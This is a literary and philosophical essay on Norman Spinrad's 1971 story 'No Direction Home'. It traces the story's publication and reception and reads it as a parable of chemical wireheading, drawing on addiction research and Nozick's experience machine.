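# Norman Spinrad's "No Direction Home" as a parable of chemical wireheading

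## What happens in the story

"No Direction Home", a short story by the American science fiction writer Norman Spinrad, first appeared in 1971. It is set in a near-future United States where drugs for every state of mind are legal and ordinary. In the last scene, a man called Jonesy sees everything, including himself and his friend Kip, as machinery running down in an empty universe. Kip, who is high and very happy, tells him that he is having a bad trip. On the most natural reading, Jonesy has taken nothing and is seeing the world without drugs.

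The story is an early example of chemical wireheading, a label others coined later. Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system instead of through events in the world. The idea goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on a small current. When the electrode was in certain regions, especially the septal area deep in the middle of the brain, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, in some cases hundreds of times an hour, though it gave them no food or water. They stopped soon after the experimenters cut the current. Olds and Milner measured pressing, so the rats' enjoyment is an inference. Some later neuroscientists have resisted that inference because an animal can want something badly without liking it much.

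The word "wireheading" comes from Larry Niven's fiction, in which "wireheads" are people addicted to an electric current wired into the brain's pleasure center. In Niven's "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), a man is found starved to death with such a device plugged into his skull. Chemical wireheading uses drugs for the same purpose. The difference matters to Spinrad's plot because a drug spreads through the whole brain and tends to have unintended effects.

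The label also fits the story only loosely. In *Drug Themes in Science Fiction*, an annotated bibliography for the National Institute on Drug Abuse, the novelist Robert Silverberg (1974) sorted stories by what their drugs do. Silverberg put "No Direction Home" under "mind-expanders," drugs that bring visions or a sense of oneness with the cosmos, with LSD as the real-world model, rather than under "euphorics," which simply give pleasure, roughly as alcohol does. So the characters are often after something richer than a rat's reward, but like the rat, they get the state of mind without whatever would ordinarily have led to it.

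### The early scenes

By Silverberg's account, drug use among middle-class Americans took off in the mid-1960s and peaked around 1970, so Spinrad could draw his premise from what was happening around him. Legal marijuana and psychedelics were already part of the background in his novel *Bug Jack Barron* (1969), and they are central to the short story. Psychedelics of all kinds, including many that did not exist in 1971, are sold to people at every level of society, and Spinrad works out in some detail what a legal psychedelics industry would look like.

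The story opens in the middle of a conversation between two chemists who work out of a garage. Richardson takes another hit and boasts to Will that he once managed to stuff everything back into Pandora's box. In the Greek myth, Pandora opens a jar (a box in later versions) and releases the world's evils, which nobody can put back. Richardson is talking about Pandora Deutchman, and he says everybody in the biochemistry department did the same at one time or another. The dirty joke is a fairly efficient way to establish that the drugs are out for good and that the people who released them are relaxed enough to make puns about it.

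According to SF Magazines' *Best SF*, a review of one of the anthologies that reprinted the story, the pair discuss their new drug, which the multinationals will eventually copy. An underground chemist of the 1960s had to think about the police, but legalization has turned these two into small inventors competing in a market dominated by large firms. A new state of consciousness is now a product they can sell for a limited time before imitations arrive.

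Spinrad then moves from the garage to the military. A general and a scientist discuss a drug that Moonbase staff take for claustrophobia. Its side effects are violence and, in the slur of the period, "faggotry." The proposed remedy is a second drug to suppress the sexual desire that the first one arouses. The scene treats homosexuality as a malfunction, which was also the official view of American psychiatry at the time. The American Psychiatric Association did not drop it from its list of disorders until the end of 1973.

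The base is cramped and people cannot step outside, so they panic. The first compound adjusts them to the base but disturbs something else in them, and the second compound adjusts them to the first. Anyone who accepts the first step will find it hard to object to the second, and there is no obvious place to stop, because the second drug will presumably have side effects of its own. Other writers had used the same idea more hopefully. In *The Peacock King* (1965), a story by McCombs and White that Silverberg also lists, two astronauts train on LSD until they can bear a faster-than-light jump. The drug enlarges what they can do, whereas Spinrad's general only wants to keep a garrison quiet.

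In the next conversation, two cardinals discuss whether the Church should use a psychedelic communion wafer, which could give communicants a direct experience of God. SF Magazines' reviewer explains that direct experience threatens the Church's role as an intermediary. A believer who can meet God through a drug has less need of clergy.

This scene also fits the wireheading pattern, though no one is panicking in a sealed room and the wafer offers something grander than calm. People usually reach such an experience, if at all, through prayer, discipline and a lifetime of practice, which the wafer lets them skip. A theologian might be expected to ask first whether the communicant had met God or only felt that way. The objection that the wafer endangers the institution is separate, and would stand even if the experience were genuine. Aldous Huxley took an optimistic view of the same possibility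 in his novel *Island* (1962), whose utopians call their hallucinogen "the reality-revealer," whereas Spinrad leaves the matter to administrators.

Parents and pediatricians appear next, according to a reader's comment on the Goodreads page for *No Direction Home*, the 1975 collection named after the story. Their presence brings children into a market that has so far served soldiers, churchgoers and the chemists' own friends.

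### Jonesy and Kip

In the last scene, where no one is discussing a product, Jonesy tries to tell Kip what he sees. He says reality is "just a great big ugly machine made up of lots of other machines," and that he and Kip are machines too, lumps of dead matter kept alive by chemical and electric processes. Kip, meanwhile, feels golden sunlight soaking through his skin and the wind making love to the soles of his feet, and the core of his being has become a "miniature stellar phoenix." He cannot imagine why anyone would put himself in a reality like Jonesy's.

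Spinrad tells the scene from both characters' points of view. Kip thinks, "What was all this machinery crap?" and a few lines later Jonesy thinks, "How could he explain it?" Spinrad conveys the bliss and the horror equally strongly, each in the words of the character who feels it, and the narrator never says who is right.

In Jonesy's explanation, which he mostly fails to say aloud, the universe is almost entirely vacuum, endless in space and time, with a little dead matter here and there. Through a long series of accidents, some of this matter fell together into slime and then into biochemical clockwork, and some of the clockwork grew complicated enough to think. That is all there ever was or will be, and it is running down until everything is dead.

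Much of Jonesy's vision is ordinary twentieth-century science, told by someone who is having a terrible time. A physicist could agree with him about the vacuum, the accidents and the running down without calling life a contamination or the machine ugly. The facts do not require those judgments, and to that extent Kip has a point when he treats the vision as a mood.

Kip's own case is weaker than it sounds. He tells Jonesy that he is not seeing the universe the way it really is, and then adds, "as if that meant anything." He first assumes that there is a way the universe really is, and then denies it. "Reality is all in your head," he goes on. If that were so, Jonesy's version would be as good as his, and the only reason to prefer Kip's would be that it feels better. In Kip's world that is probably reason enough. His joy also comes from a chemical acting on a brain, so it depends on the same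 fact that horrifies his friend, though he is too happy to notice. The chemists in the garage and the scientist with his Moonbase prescriptions work from the same assumption every day, and it doesn't seem to bother them.

The exchange depends on a piece of slang that has since faded. Kip tells Jonesy, "You're just freaking out behind nothing." To a reader now, this looks like a clumsy way of saying "over nothing," and Kip does roughly mean that there is nothing to be upset about. But in the drug talk of the 1960s, "behind" could also mean "under the influence of," as in "freaking out behind acid." In that sense, Kip has told Jonesy that he is freaking out without having taken any drug. Jonesy agrees that he is freaking out behind nothing, but gives "nothing" another meaning: "Like zero. Like cipher. Like the void." He has taken nothing, and he also thinks the universe amounts to nothing.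 "Bummer," Kip's name for Jonesy's condition, first meant a bad trip and only later came to mean any disappointment.

The pun is one reason to think that Jonesy is sober. He may instead have swallowed something that removes the usual effects, an idea that would have been familiar at the time. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Drugs* entry gives two examples from the 1960s. William S. Burroughs used apomorphine as a counter-drug in *Nova Express* (1964), and Philip K. Dick imagined anti-hallucinogens in "Faith of Our Fathers" (1967) that replace one shared hallucination with any of twelve incompatible realities. Robert Sheckley's "Down the Digestive Tract," from the same year as Spinrad's story, comes closest to Spinrad's joke. In Silverberg's summary, a chemist gives a friend a mixture of hallucinogens. Both turn out to be aliens, part insect and part reptile, and the friend hallucinates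 that he is a human being in our world.

Jonesy seems to reach ordinary life by going without drugs, whereas Sheckley's alien needs a drug to get there. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Jonesy's ordeal as a "drugless 'reality trip,'" and the SF Magazines review describes a man whose trouble is reality and not drugs. The blurb for the 1975 collection, reproduced on Goodreads, uses the phrase "straight trip," and "straight" was the usual word for someone who had taken nothing. These descriptions are secondhand, and a blurb is not much of an authority, but they agree with one another and with the pun, while the counter-drug reading has no comparable support.

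The scene is also more biting because Jonesy is sober. If he had taken an antidote, he would be just another customer who had bought the wrong drug. But Kip has no category for a person who isn't on anything, so he takes Jonesy's symptoms for a bad trip and tells him, as a considerate friend would, to take it easy and that it isn't real. He means it kindly, but this is advice for someone who is hallucinating, and Jonesy is seeing what is really there. A man who had never taken drugs might not find the same view so unbearable.

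### Form and title

Spinrad builds the story from separate scenes, each with its own characters and its own compound, and no character appears throughout. The best-documented scenes are all conversations between two people: chemist and chemist, general and scientist, cardinal and cardinal, Jonesy and Kip. One Goodreads reader compares the story to Isaac Asimov's work because people talk a great deal and not much happens. Another complains that the explanations crowd out the story. Both have a point, since there is little plot in the sense of a person who wants something and meets obstacles.

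The story's form is good at showing how a habit spreads. This is plainest in the Moonbase scene, where a state of mind is causing trouble and the response is one compound, then another. The cardinals already have their compound and are arguing over what it would do to the Church. Each conversation is reasonable on its own terms. The general has a base to run, and nobody in the story has to decide that the whole country should live this way. A single hero would probably have spoiled the effect, because a hero tends to become the person who sees what is wrong. Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) has malcontents who cannot accept its soft pleasures, and the state exiles them to islands. Spinrad's nearest equivalent is Jonesy, who has no program of rebellion and very much wants the experience to stop.

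The order of the scenes matters too. The early scenes follow people who design drugs or decide what others should take, and they talk about minds from the outside, as something to adjust. The story shows the thoughts of two people living with the results only at the end.

The title comes from Bob Dylan's "Like a Rolling Stone," released in 1965, six years before the story. In the chorus, Dylan asks a woman who once had money and admirers, and now has to scrounge for her next meal, how it feels to be on her own with no direction home. Spinrad's characters buy drugs to choose how they feel, so they never face that question unprepared. Jonesy is the exception. He has just seen the plain world that existed before the drugs, which would have to be "home" for him.

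## Publication and first readers

"No Direction Home" first appeared in Britain, although Spinrad lived in Los Angeles. The British novelist and editor Michael Moorcock included it in *New Worlds Quarterly 2*, a paperback anthology that Sphere Books published in September 1971, according to the book site Risingshadow. *New Worlds* had been a magazine until 1970. Moorcock had taken it over in 1964 and made it the center of the New Wave, a movement of writers who wanted science fiction to have the style and range of subject of modern literary fiction.

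Spinrad had already caused the magazine some trouble. When Moorcock began serializing *Bug Jack Barron* in December 1967, the newsagent chain W. H. Smith refused to stock *New Worlds*. The *New Worlds* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction attributes this largely to the novel's language. The dispute reached Parliament because the magazine had a public grant from the Arts Council, and Spinrad recalls in an autobiography he wrote at 53 that someone there called him a "degenerate." His American publisher, Doubleday, had offered to take the book if he removed the sex, drugs and politics, and he replied that this would leave a novelette. So by 1971 he knew an editor in London who was unlikely to object to a story in which everyone takes drugs without being arrested.

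American editors soon reprinted the story. Five publishers issued anthologies of the best science fiction of 1971, and two included it: Terry Carr's *The Best Science Fiction of the Year*, published in July 1972, and Harry Harrison and Brian Aldiss's *Best SF: 1971*, which ends with it. Harrison made the selections for the latter, and Aldiss acted as his scout in Britain and Europe. Only one story that year appeared in three of the five anthologies, and only seven besides Spinrad's appeared in two.

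Michel Parry reprinted "No Direction Home" in *Dream Trips* (1974), a British paperback of drug stories, and a year later it appeared in a college textbook, *Social Problems Through Science Fiction*. According to FantLab's contents list, the textbook opens with three stories about overpopulation, by Robert Sheckley, Philip José Farmer and J. G. Ballard, followed by George P. Elliott and Ray Bradbury on race. Spinrad's story comes a little later, presumably as the reading on drugs. The textbook would have presented it to students as a description of a social problem, although the characters in its early scenes think they are solving problems.

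The story is about eighteen pages long, and Author Wars, a bibliographic site, lists eleven titles that have included it. Among them are Moorcock's retrospective *New Worlds: An Anthology* (1983) and a 991-page survey, *Sense of Wonder: A Century of Science Fiction*.

### Spinrad's own comments

Spinrad reprinted the story in three books of his own, starting with *Modern Science Fiction* (1974), which he calls a "teaching anthology." According to the Science Fiction Awards Database, he chose 21 stories, from John W. Campbell's "Twilight" (1934) to work from 1971, and wrote essays to go between them under the headings "The Golden Age," "The Postwar Awakening" and "The Full Flowering." He included only one story of his own, "No Direction Home." Choosing it over the earlier "Carcinoma Angels," which he regarded as his breakthrough, suggests that he thought well of it, or at least thought it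 would be useful for teaching.

The story then gave its name to Spinrad's 1975 collection and appeared again in *The Star-Spangled Future* (1979). *American Dream or American Nightmare?*, by Reading Champion, reproduces Spinrad's description of the 1979 book. He says he had believed he was writing disconnected stories about whatever came into his head, but "they all turned out to be about America." He calls the country "a precog flash of the future of the species," meaning a glimpse of what everyone else will get later, and ends with "We have seen the future and it is us." The last line plays on "We have met the enemy and he is us," from Walt Kelly's comic strip *Pogo*.

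These remarks fit a reading of the story as a satire of America, in which drugs are one more thing Americans have learned to make and sell. But they cover a whole collection, so they don't settle anything about Jonesy and Kip.

Spinrad's life also makes it hard to read the story as an anti-drug tract. He had taken peyote before he smoked marijuana, and he writes in his autobiography that drugs helped his work and that he doesn't regret them. As a psychology student, he proposed a term paper on the mental states that peyote produces, with his own experience as one source, but his professor wanted footnotes and turned it down.

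Spinrad was much less fond of the drug business. In 1966 he lived on the edge of Haight-Ashbury, the San Francisco district soon to be famous for its hippies. Almost nobody there had a job, he recalls, so the neighborhood lived off selling drugs, through a chain of dealers from wholesalers down to penniless go-betweens who sold single doses to high school students. He saw people smoke coffee grounds and match heads when they had nothing better, and inject hot water for the sensation. Some of his neighbors thought him a square because he wouldn't deal. Then two men who said they were big LSD dealers told him, as a joke, that two in every hundred of their doses were cyanide, and he left for Los Angeles the next week.

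Soon afterwards, as *Bug Jack Barron* took shape, Spinrad wondered what immortality would mean "as an item of commerce." In "No Direction Home" he seems to ask the same question about states of mind. Legalization in the story has presumably removed both the cyanide and the police, but the drug business continues and has become respectable.

### The story as satire of an industry

The story can be read as an extrapolation, which in science fiction means imagining how something that already exists might develop. Spinrad takes the drug use of 1970 and adds the ordinary habits of American business, including worries about competitors and complaints from customers. Much of the comedy comes from characters discussing ecstasy and terror as if they were ordinary products like floor wax.

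Frederik Pohl had tried a simpler version of the joke in "What to Do Until the Analyst Comes" (1956). In Silverberg's summary, a lung cancer scare sends researchers looking for a replacement for cigarettes, and they develop Cheery-Gum, a cheap euphoric that is supposed to be harmless and non-addictive. Soon everyone is chewing it and is too content to work. They all insist they could stop if they had a reason to, but they never have one. The narrator, an advertising man, is allergic to the gum and so has to stay sober. Spinrad imagines a whole market of drugs instead of a single product, and his sober man gets no comfort from being able to see what has happened.

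Silverberg's entry on "No Direction Home" is the clearest early statement of the satirical reading. His bibliography was part of a series that included volumes on employment, pregnancy and death. He argued for including science fiction because most of its readers were between 15 and 25, roughly the age of most drug users, and because the fiction might show where their habits were heading. Boing Boing's *Robert Silverberg's government-funded guide to the psychoactive drugs of sf* (2015) reports that he remembered little about the job except having to fight for his fee.

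Silverberg's two-sentence entry covers the setting, the commercial drug industry, and the story's speculation about "the forms future drugs may take," but does not mention the ending. He gives away the twist in Sheckley's "Down the Digestive Tract" and reports that the parachutists in R. A. Lafferty's "Sky" die in ecstasy when they hit the ground, so he was not trying to avoid spoilers. He may have been short of space, but more likely he thought drug researchers could learn more from the imaginary industry than from a character's despair about the universe.

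His categories would not have fit Jonesy in any case, because each describes something a drug does and Jonesy is sober. Besides euphorics and mind-expanders, he used seven labels. Panaceas calm people without necessarily making them happy, and mind-controllers let one person direct another. Some drugs raise intelligence, some sharpen the senses, and some let minds communicate directly. Mind-injurers are weapons. Reality-testers let the user see past everyday appearances to what is "really" there, which describes Jonesy's experience quite well.

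"Mind-expanders" is a reasonable label for most of what Spinrad's characters take, though the Moonbase claustrophobia drug is closer to a panacea. Silverberg could have used both labels, as he sometimes did for other works. He also put Spinrad's two other entries, *Bug Jack Barron* and "Carcinoma Angels," under mind-expanders. In "Carcinoma Angels" a man dying of cancer takes huge doses of hallucinogens, enters his own body to fight the tumor cells, wins, and then can't get out. So Silverberg used the label for a kind of drug, whether or not taking it was a good idea.

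Silverberg separately classed drug stories as cautionary or visionary. Cautionary stories show drugs making people weak and idle, and perhaps leaving them under a dictator. In visionary stories, drugs give people spiritual or mental powers they could not otherwise have, and a better society may follow. He thought the visionary kind had become much more common since 1965. In his experience, most science fiction writers were conventional people who depended on a mass audience, and they had waited for public opinion to change first.

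The *Perception* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction takes nearly the opposite view of the period. It claims that very few writers believed drugs could reveal a better reality, and that even in the 1960s stories of distorted perception were more common. Silverberg's examples of hopeful stories about drugs include two of his own novels, so the trend may have looked stronger to him than it was.

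He does not say which kind "No Direction Home" is, and it doesn't fit either very well. Spinrad's drug users are not idle, and they face no dictator. They have more products to choose from, but there is no sign that they have reached a higher phase of existence. If the story is cautionary, it must be warning about something other than laziness or tyranny.

Silverberg marks the two ends of the range with two drugs from Aldous Huxley. In *Brave New World* the state gives its workers soma to keep them tranquil, and Silverberg takes Huxley to mean that people who need such help are less than they could be. After trying mescaline and LSD, Huxley wrote admiringly in *Island* of a hallucinogen he called moksha, a Sanskrit word for spiritual release. Spinrad's America sells both kinds of drug. The Moonbase drug acts like soma, and the cardinals' wafer would act like moksha. Huxley gave each drug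 a matching society, a controlling state for soma and a contemplative island for moksha, whereas Spinrad leaves both to supply and demand. By the last scene the two kinds are hard to tell apart. Kip's bliss sounds like moksha, but it also keeps him, as soma would, from taking his friend's trouble seriously.

### Reviewers and the ending

P. Schuyler Miller, the book reviewer for the American magazine *Analog*, covered all five best-of-the-year anthologies in one column in May 1973. In the extracts that SF Magazines reprints, he calls "No Direction Home" "a chilling story of two chemists designing drugs that will custom-tailor life styles." He says it is certainly "relevant," a word then fashionable for fiction about current social questions, but he is less sure whether it is New Wave ("I suppose so"). He also thinks more of the editors should have picked it, which is high praise in a column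 where he says he has no room for a dozen or more other excellent stories.

A reader who had only Miller's sentence would expect a story about the two chemists, who appear only at the beginning. Miller leaves out the soldiers, the clergy and the last scene. He was writing for people who might buy the books, so he may have left out the ending on purpose, and it may well have been part of what chilled him. But what he describes as chilling is the idea that a technician could tailor a way of life to someone. Aldiss, in his afterword to *Best SF: 1971*, listed "life-style" with drugs, Jesus and pollution as one of the "trendy topics of our day."

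SF Magazines' reviewer, writing much later, gives the last scene more room than any other, with a long quotation and a spoiler warning, but still calls the story "witty." He finds Jonesy's speech bleak, but it does not spoil his enjoyment of the rest. He had remembered the opening joke about Pandora Deutchman for decades after first reading the story. He was amused by the same two chemists who had unsettled Miller. Both responses make sense, because the chemists are cheerful men doing something alarming. The alarm was probably easier to feel in 1973, when many people still thought psychedelics might soon be legal.

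The *Perception* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction focuses on the story's ending and omits the drug industry. Its one-sentence summary ends with "naked reality" as the worst trip of all. Two readers say something similar in the comments on *Short Fiction Reviews* (SFRuminations, 2022), a blog post about "The Weed of Time," another of Spinrad's drug stories. One had just reread "No Direction Home" and found it fairly straightforward, with less to think about than "The Weed of Time." That reader sees it as a story about people who "can't even imagine plain reality." The other calls the story, or at least its ending, "cute" and adds that someone was bound to write it.

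That last remark is a little unkind, but the weakness is real. Once a writer has imagined a country where everyone is always on something, a bad trip on nothing is the obvious punch line, and a reader who sees the story as a joke may feel finished with it at that point. The ending also changes what the story seems to be about. Silverberg and Miller, who don't mention it, describe the people who make drugs and their trade, while the readers who do mention it describe the customers and what has happened to them.

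## The story as a warning against engineering moods directly

Readers who dwell on the ending can easily take it as a warning. A society that lets people set their own moods with drugs, on this reading, will end up unable to bear ordinary life or even recognize it. An opponent of wireheading could hardly ask for a better illustration, but no writer on wireheading or on hedonism seems to have used it. (Hedonism here means the view that how good a life is depends only on how it feels from the inside.)

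These writers cite other stories instead of Spinrad's. Alexey Turchin and a co-author, who treat wireheading as a possible threat to civilization, cite a novel by the Strugatsky brothers about an electronic drug so pleasant that its users die of exhaustion. *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay sympathetic to lifelong bliss, names Huxley's soma and the lever-pressing rat as the stereotypes that put people off the idea. The closest thing in print to a warning drawn from Spinrad's story is a remark in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* that the story suggests how hard it is to market mere reality when happier options are available. The remark leaves open whether that should worry anyone. A warning based on the story therefore has to draw on arguments that psychologists and philosophers made about other subjects.

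People tend to conflate two arguments here. One concerns how repeated drug use affects a person's mood after the drug wears off, and the other concerns what happens to people's regard for the truth when feeling good is the only test they apply. A drug could be open to either objection without the other.

### The argument from dependence

People who take mood drugs regularly may lower their hedonic baseline, which is how good or bad they feel when nothing in particular is affecting their mood. Being sober then feels worse, and they need the next drug more than they needed the first. If this is what happened to Jonesy, his horror comes from the drugs rather than from the universe.

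The best-known account of how this could work appeared three years after the story, in Solomon and Corbit's *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974). The paper proposed that the brain automatically counteracts strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant. A drug sets off a primary reaction, the a-process, which rises quickly and lasts about as long as the drug does. The a-process sets off an opposing reaction, the b-process, which builds and fades slowly. At any moment, the person feels the difference between the two. When the drug wears off, the a-process stops but the b-process continues unopposed for a while, so the person feels the opposite of what the drug produced. Repeated use strengthens the b-process but leaves the a-process much as it was, and disuse weakens the b-process again.

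Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose a person's ordinary mood is 0 and a drug adds 5 points.

| Illustrative example | Drug's effect | Counter-reaction | Mood on the drug | Mood just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dose | +5 | −1 | +4 | −1 |
| After months of use | +5 | −4 | +1 | −4 |

The new user feels wonderful and then slightly flat, while the experienced user feels a little better than normal and then miserable. But the gap between being on and off the drug is 5 points in both rows, so an experienced user who compares only those two states will think the drug works as well as ever. To get back to +4, this user would need a drug that adds 8 points. If the counter-reaction then grew in proportion, to 6.4, the stronger drug would soon yield only +1.6, followed by a drop to −6.4.

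The theory also covers unpleasant experiences. The subtitle of *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (Solomon, 1980) is "The Costs of Pleasure and the Benefits of Pain," and skydiving is a standard example of the benefits. Beginners are terrified in the air and dazed with relief on the ground. After many jumps, they feel less terror, and the elation after landing grows and can last for hours.

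In Solomon and Corbit's account, the damage should heal, because the b-process weakens when nothing triggers it. George Koob and Michel Le Moal later proposed that heavy drug use can leave the brain's reward system at a lower set point long after the drug is gone, which would be much closer to a moved baseline.

The evidence from people is mixed. In 1988 Sandra Brown and Marc Schuckit reported on 191 men in treatment for alcoholism. Soon after admission, 42 percent had clinically significant depression, but after four weeks without alcohol, only 6 percent did.

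Nora Volkow and colleagues found a hint of longer-lasting effects in 2014, when they compared 24 heavy marijuana users with 24 other people. They gave everyone methylphenidate, a stimulant that raises dopamine in the brain. The marijuana users reacted less strongly to it and reported less of a high, and on questionnaires they described fewer positive emotions and more negative ones. But both groups were measured at only one point in time, so the study can't show whether marijuana caused these differences. People who already felt less positive emotion may have been more likely to take up marijuana.

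Lee Robins's study of American soldiers is even stronger evidence against a permanent trap. Her subjects came home from Vietnam in September 1971, the month the story was first on sale. About a fifth had been addicted to narcotics there, and of those only about 5 percent relapsed within ten months of returning. The relapse rate doesn't measure mood, and some of the men may have been unhappy. Still, most of them managed without the drug once they had left a place where heroin was cheap and everywhere, an escape that nobody in Spinrad's America has.

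The kind of drug matters as well. Tolerance to LSD builds up within days and disappears almost as fast, and American psychiatry's diagnostic manual lists no withdrawal syndrome for hallucinogens. Most of Spinrad's drugs are psychedelics, so judging by the real ones, Jonesy ought to be fine. But many of the drugs in the story are imaginary, and Spinrad could give them any aftereffects he wanted.

Turchin and his co-author quote a case that casts doubt on their own view that tolerance is a problem only for chemical wireheading. They reason that an electrode avoids the problem because it acts on neurons directly. In the case they quote, doctors had implanted electrodes in a woman's brain to treat severe pain, and one electrode also produced erotic sensations. She began stimulating herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, until the finger she used on the dial developed an ulcer.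 She tampered with the device to make the current stronger, which looks a lot like tolerance. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back. Her case can't settle the matter for electrodes in general, because she was one patient with a painful illness, and her electrode only partly stimulated the reward system.

Spinrad's text contains less of this than one might expect. In his speech about machinery, Jonesy complains about the universe and doesn't mention craving, sickness or a drug that has worn off. Withdrawal can make a person gloomy about everything, so the speech is compatible with a lowered baseline, but so is almost any gloomy speech. The Moonbase scene comes closer because drug use escalates there, though without tolerance. The second drug treats a side effect of the first, which apparently still works perfectly well on claustrophobia.

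John D. MacDonald's "Trojan Horse Laugh" (1949) shows explicitly how a mood drug causes harm. In Silverberg's summary, an endocrinologist develops a drug that synchronizes everyone's monthly cycle of high and low spirits. This goes well until the lows arrive, when the inoculated public falls into mass hysteria and a wave of suicides. The same injection clearly causes both the good weeks and the terrible ones, whereas Spinrad leaves readers to supply any such link themselves.

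A simpler explanation, which needs no change in the brain's chemistry, is that Jonesy may find the sober world unbearable because he is comparing it with what he is used to, such as a miniature stellar phoenix. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 22 lottery winners and 22 other people how much they enjoyed everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners averaged 3.33 and the others 3.82. The study was small and the difference modest, but the idea is plausible and fits the scene rather well.

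### The argument from reality

The other argument would apply even to a perfect drug that caused no tolerance or hangover. Defenders of redesigning mood, such as David Pearce and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, hope for roughly this kind of drug. It might make the problem worse, because nothing would push its users back into sobriety.

If people judge every state of mind only by how it feels, an accurate view of the world has no advantage over a false one, except where accuracy happens to make them feel better. When the accurate view is unpleasant, they choose the false one. After a while they stop asking which view is accurate, and then they can no longer find out that they have made a mistake. Kip has reached this point when he can't see why anyone would put himself in Jonesy's reality.

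William Morrison had written a blunter version of this warning in "The Addicts" (1952), which SFRuminations reviews alongside Spinrad's "The Weed of Time." A married couple run a lighthouse in the asteroid belt. Strange creatures wait outside for them, and the beacon that might bring rescue has failed. The husband takes a drug called marak and sees no need for a plan. Marak addicts regard everyone else as "miserable, depraved creatures, practically subhuman," and he decides to cure his wife's nagging by getting her addicted too.

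A hedonist can easily explain why that husband should care about the facts, since his bliss will end when the creatures get in. Kip is a harder case because he is lying on the grass in the sun and nothing threatens him. If he has a reason to want Jonesy's view of things, it must be that the view is true.

Robert Nozick removed the practical reasons more thoroughly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would choose two years of experiences at a time, come out briefly to choose the next two, and forget while inside that they were in a machine. Everyone could plug in, so nobody would have to stay out to look after anyone else.

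Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob." And we want contact with something deeper than a world other people have made up. None of these would be a reason to refuse if only feelings mattered, so hedonism is false if people are right to refuse.

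Nozick noted that some people see psychoactive drugs as "local experience machines" while others see them as a way to a deeper reality, and he thought this explained why people argued over them so fiercely. Whether the cardinals' wafer would be another such machine or its opposite depends on whether it really put people in touch with God or only made them feel that way.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the experience machine simply because they prefer whatever life they already have. To test this, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. He asked participants to imagine that a stranger comes to their door and explains that they have mistakenly spent their whole life so far in an experience machine meant for somebody else. They can stay connected and forget the conversation, or return to their real life.

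De Brigard put versions of this to groups of about 24 students. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay in the machine. The figure was 50 percent when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 46 percent when he told them nothing about their real life. In a further version, he said only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, and 59 percent stayed. De Brigard concluded that people lean toward the status quo, so their refusal to enter Nozick's machine is poor evidence that they value reality.

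Kip is in much the same position as these students. He has spent his life in one kind of experience, and a friend tells him about another. Jonesy makes reality sound about as bad as a maximum-security prison, so if the students are any guide, most people would stay where Kip is.

But De Brigard's results don't rule out that people care about reality. Among the students who knew nothing about their real life, slightly more than half chose to leave, even though that meant giving up everything familiar for a life that could be terrible. A preference for the status quo should have kept them where they were, so they had some other motive. The wish to live in the real world is an obvious candidate, and curiosity is another. The groups were also so small that the difference between 46 and 50 percent is a single student.

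It is also unclear what those who stayed were attached to. McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) credits De Brigard with removing a common worry about Nozick's version, that plugging in means abandoning people who depend on you. But the worry seems to return in another form, since someone who has just learned that their children are part of a program may still be unable to leave them.

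Later studies point to similarly mixed motives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's original question to people in 2014, and 84 percent refused to plug in. Some of their reasons had little to do with truth. Nine percent of those who refused said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing. They feared an afternoon like Jonesy's because of how it would feel, which is a hedonistic reason. Nozick's 1989 version avoids this difficulty because people plug in for life and don't remember doing it. When Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half a lifetime in the machine, 55 percent thought the machine was the better choice.

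In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven came closest to Spinrad's setting by replacing Nozick's experience machine with a pill. While 29 percent of their participants would enter the machine, 53 percent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. Someone who takes a pill can still walk around and see friends, so people may object to Nozick's machine partly because it confines them to a tank. De Brigard goes further in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), pointing to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. The example is weaker than it looks, because those users know they are in a simulation and mostly talk to other real people.

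Kip hasn't lost touch with the world completely. He can feel the grass and hear what Jonesy tells him. Hedonists can reject Kip's view that reality is all in the head, accept Jonesy's, and still say that Kip's life is better. Kip would have been right in the world of Spinrad's earlier story "Subjectivity" (1964), which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists among those in which drug "hallucinations" actually rewrite reality, but that doesn't seem to happen on Kip's lawn.

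Jonesy's facts about a cold universe seem to make Kip's bliss a delusion, but they don't clearly count against wireheading, because they can also make that bliss look like the sensible choice. *What's Wrong with Being a Wirehead* (2013) uses similar facts to ask why we shouldn't be wireheads, given that everyone will die, the stars will burn out, and everything that ever meant anything will dissipate.

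The bleakness of Jonesy's view also doesn't make it more likely to be accurate. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson found that mildly depressed students judged their control over a light more accurately than cheerful students did. The result became famous as "depressive realism," but when Michael Moore and David Fresco pooled 75 studies with 7,305 participants in 2012, the average effect was tiny, at 0.07 of a standard deviation.

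A more worrying possibility is that a drug changes the person who has to judge it. In *Sliders*, a philosophy article written as a letter from the future, Mandik imagines brain implants that let people set their moods on a scale from 1 to 100. Someone who feels sad at 40 can move up to a cheerful 60. The disasters begin when users turn down the feelings that would have stopped them, such as revulsion and remorse, and do things they would once have found unthinkable. This is also fiction, and much more lurid than Spinrad's, but the problem is real. Kip's drug may have removed whatever would have made him take Jonesy seriously, in which case we can learn very little from his satisfaction with it.

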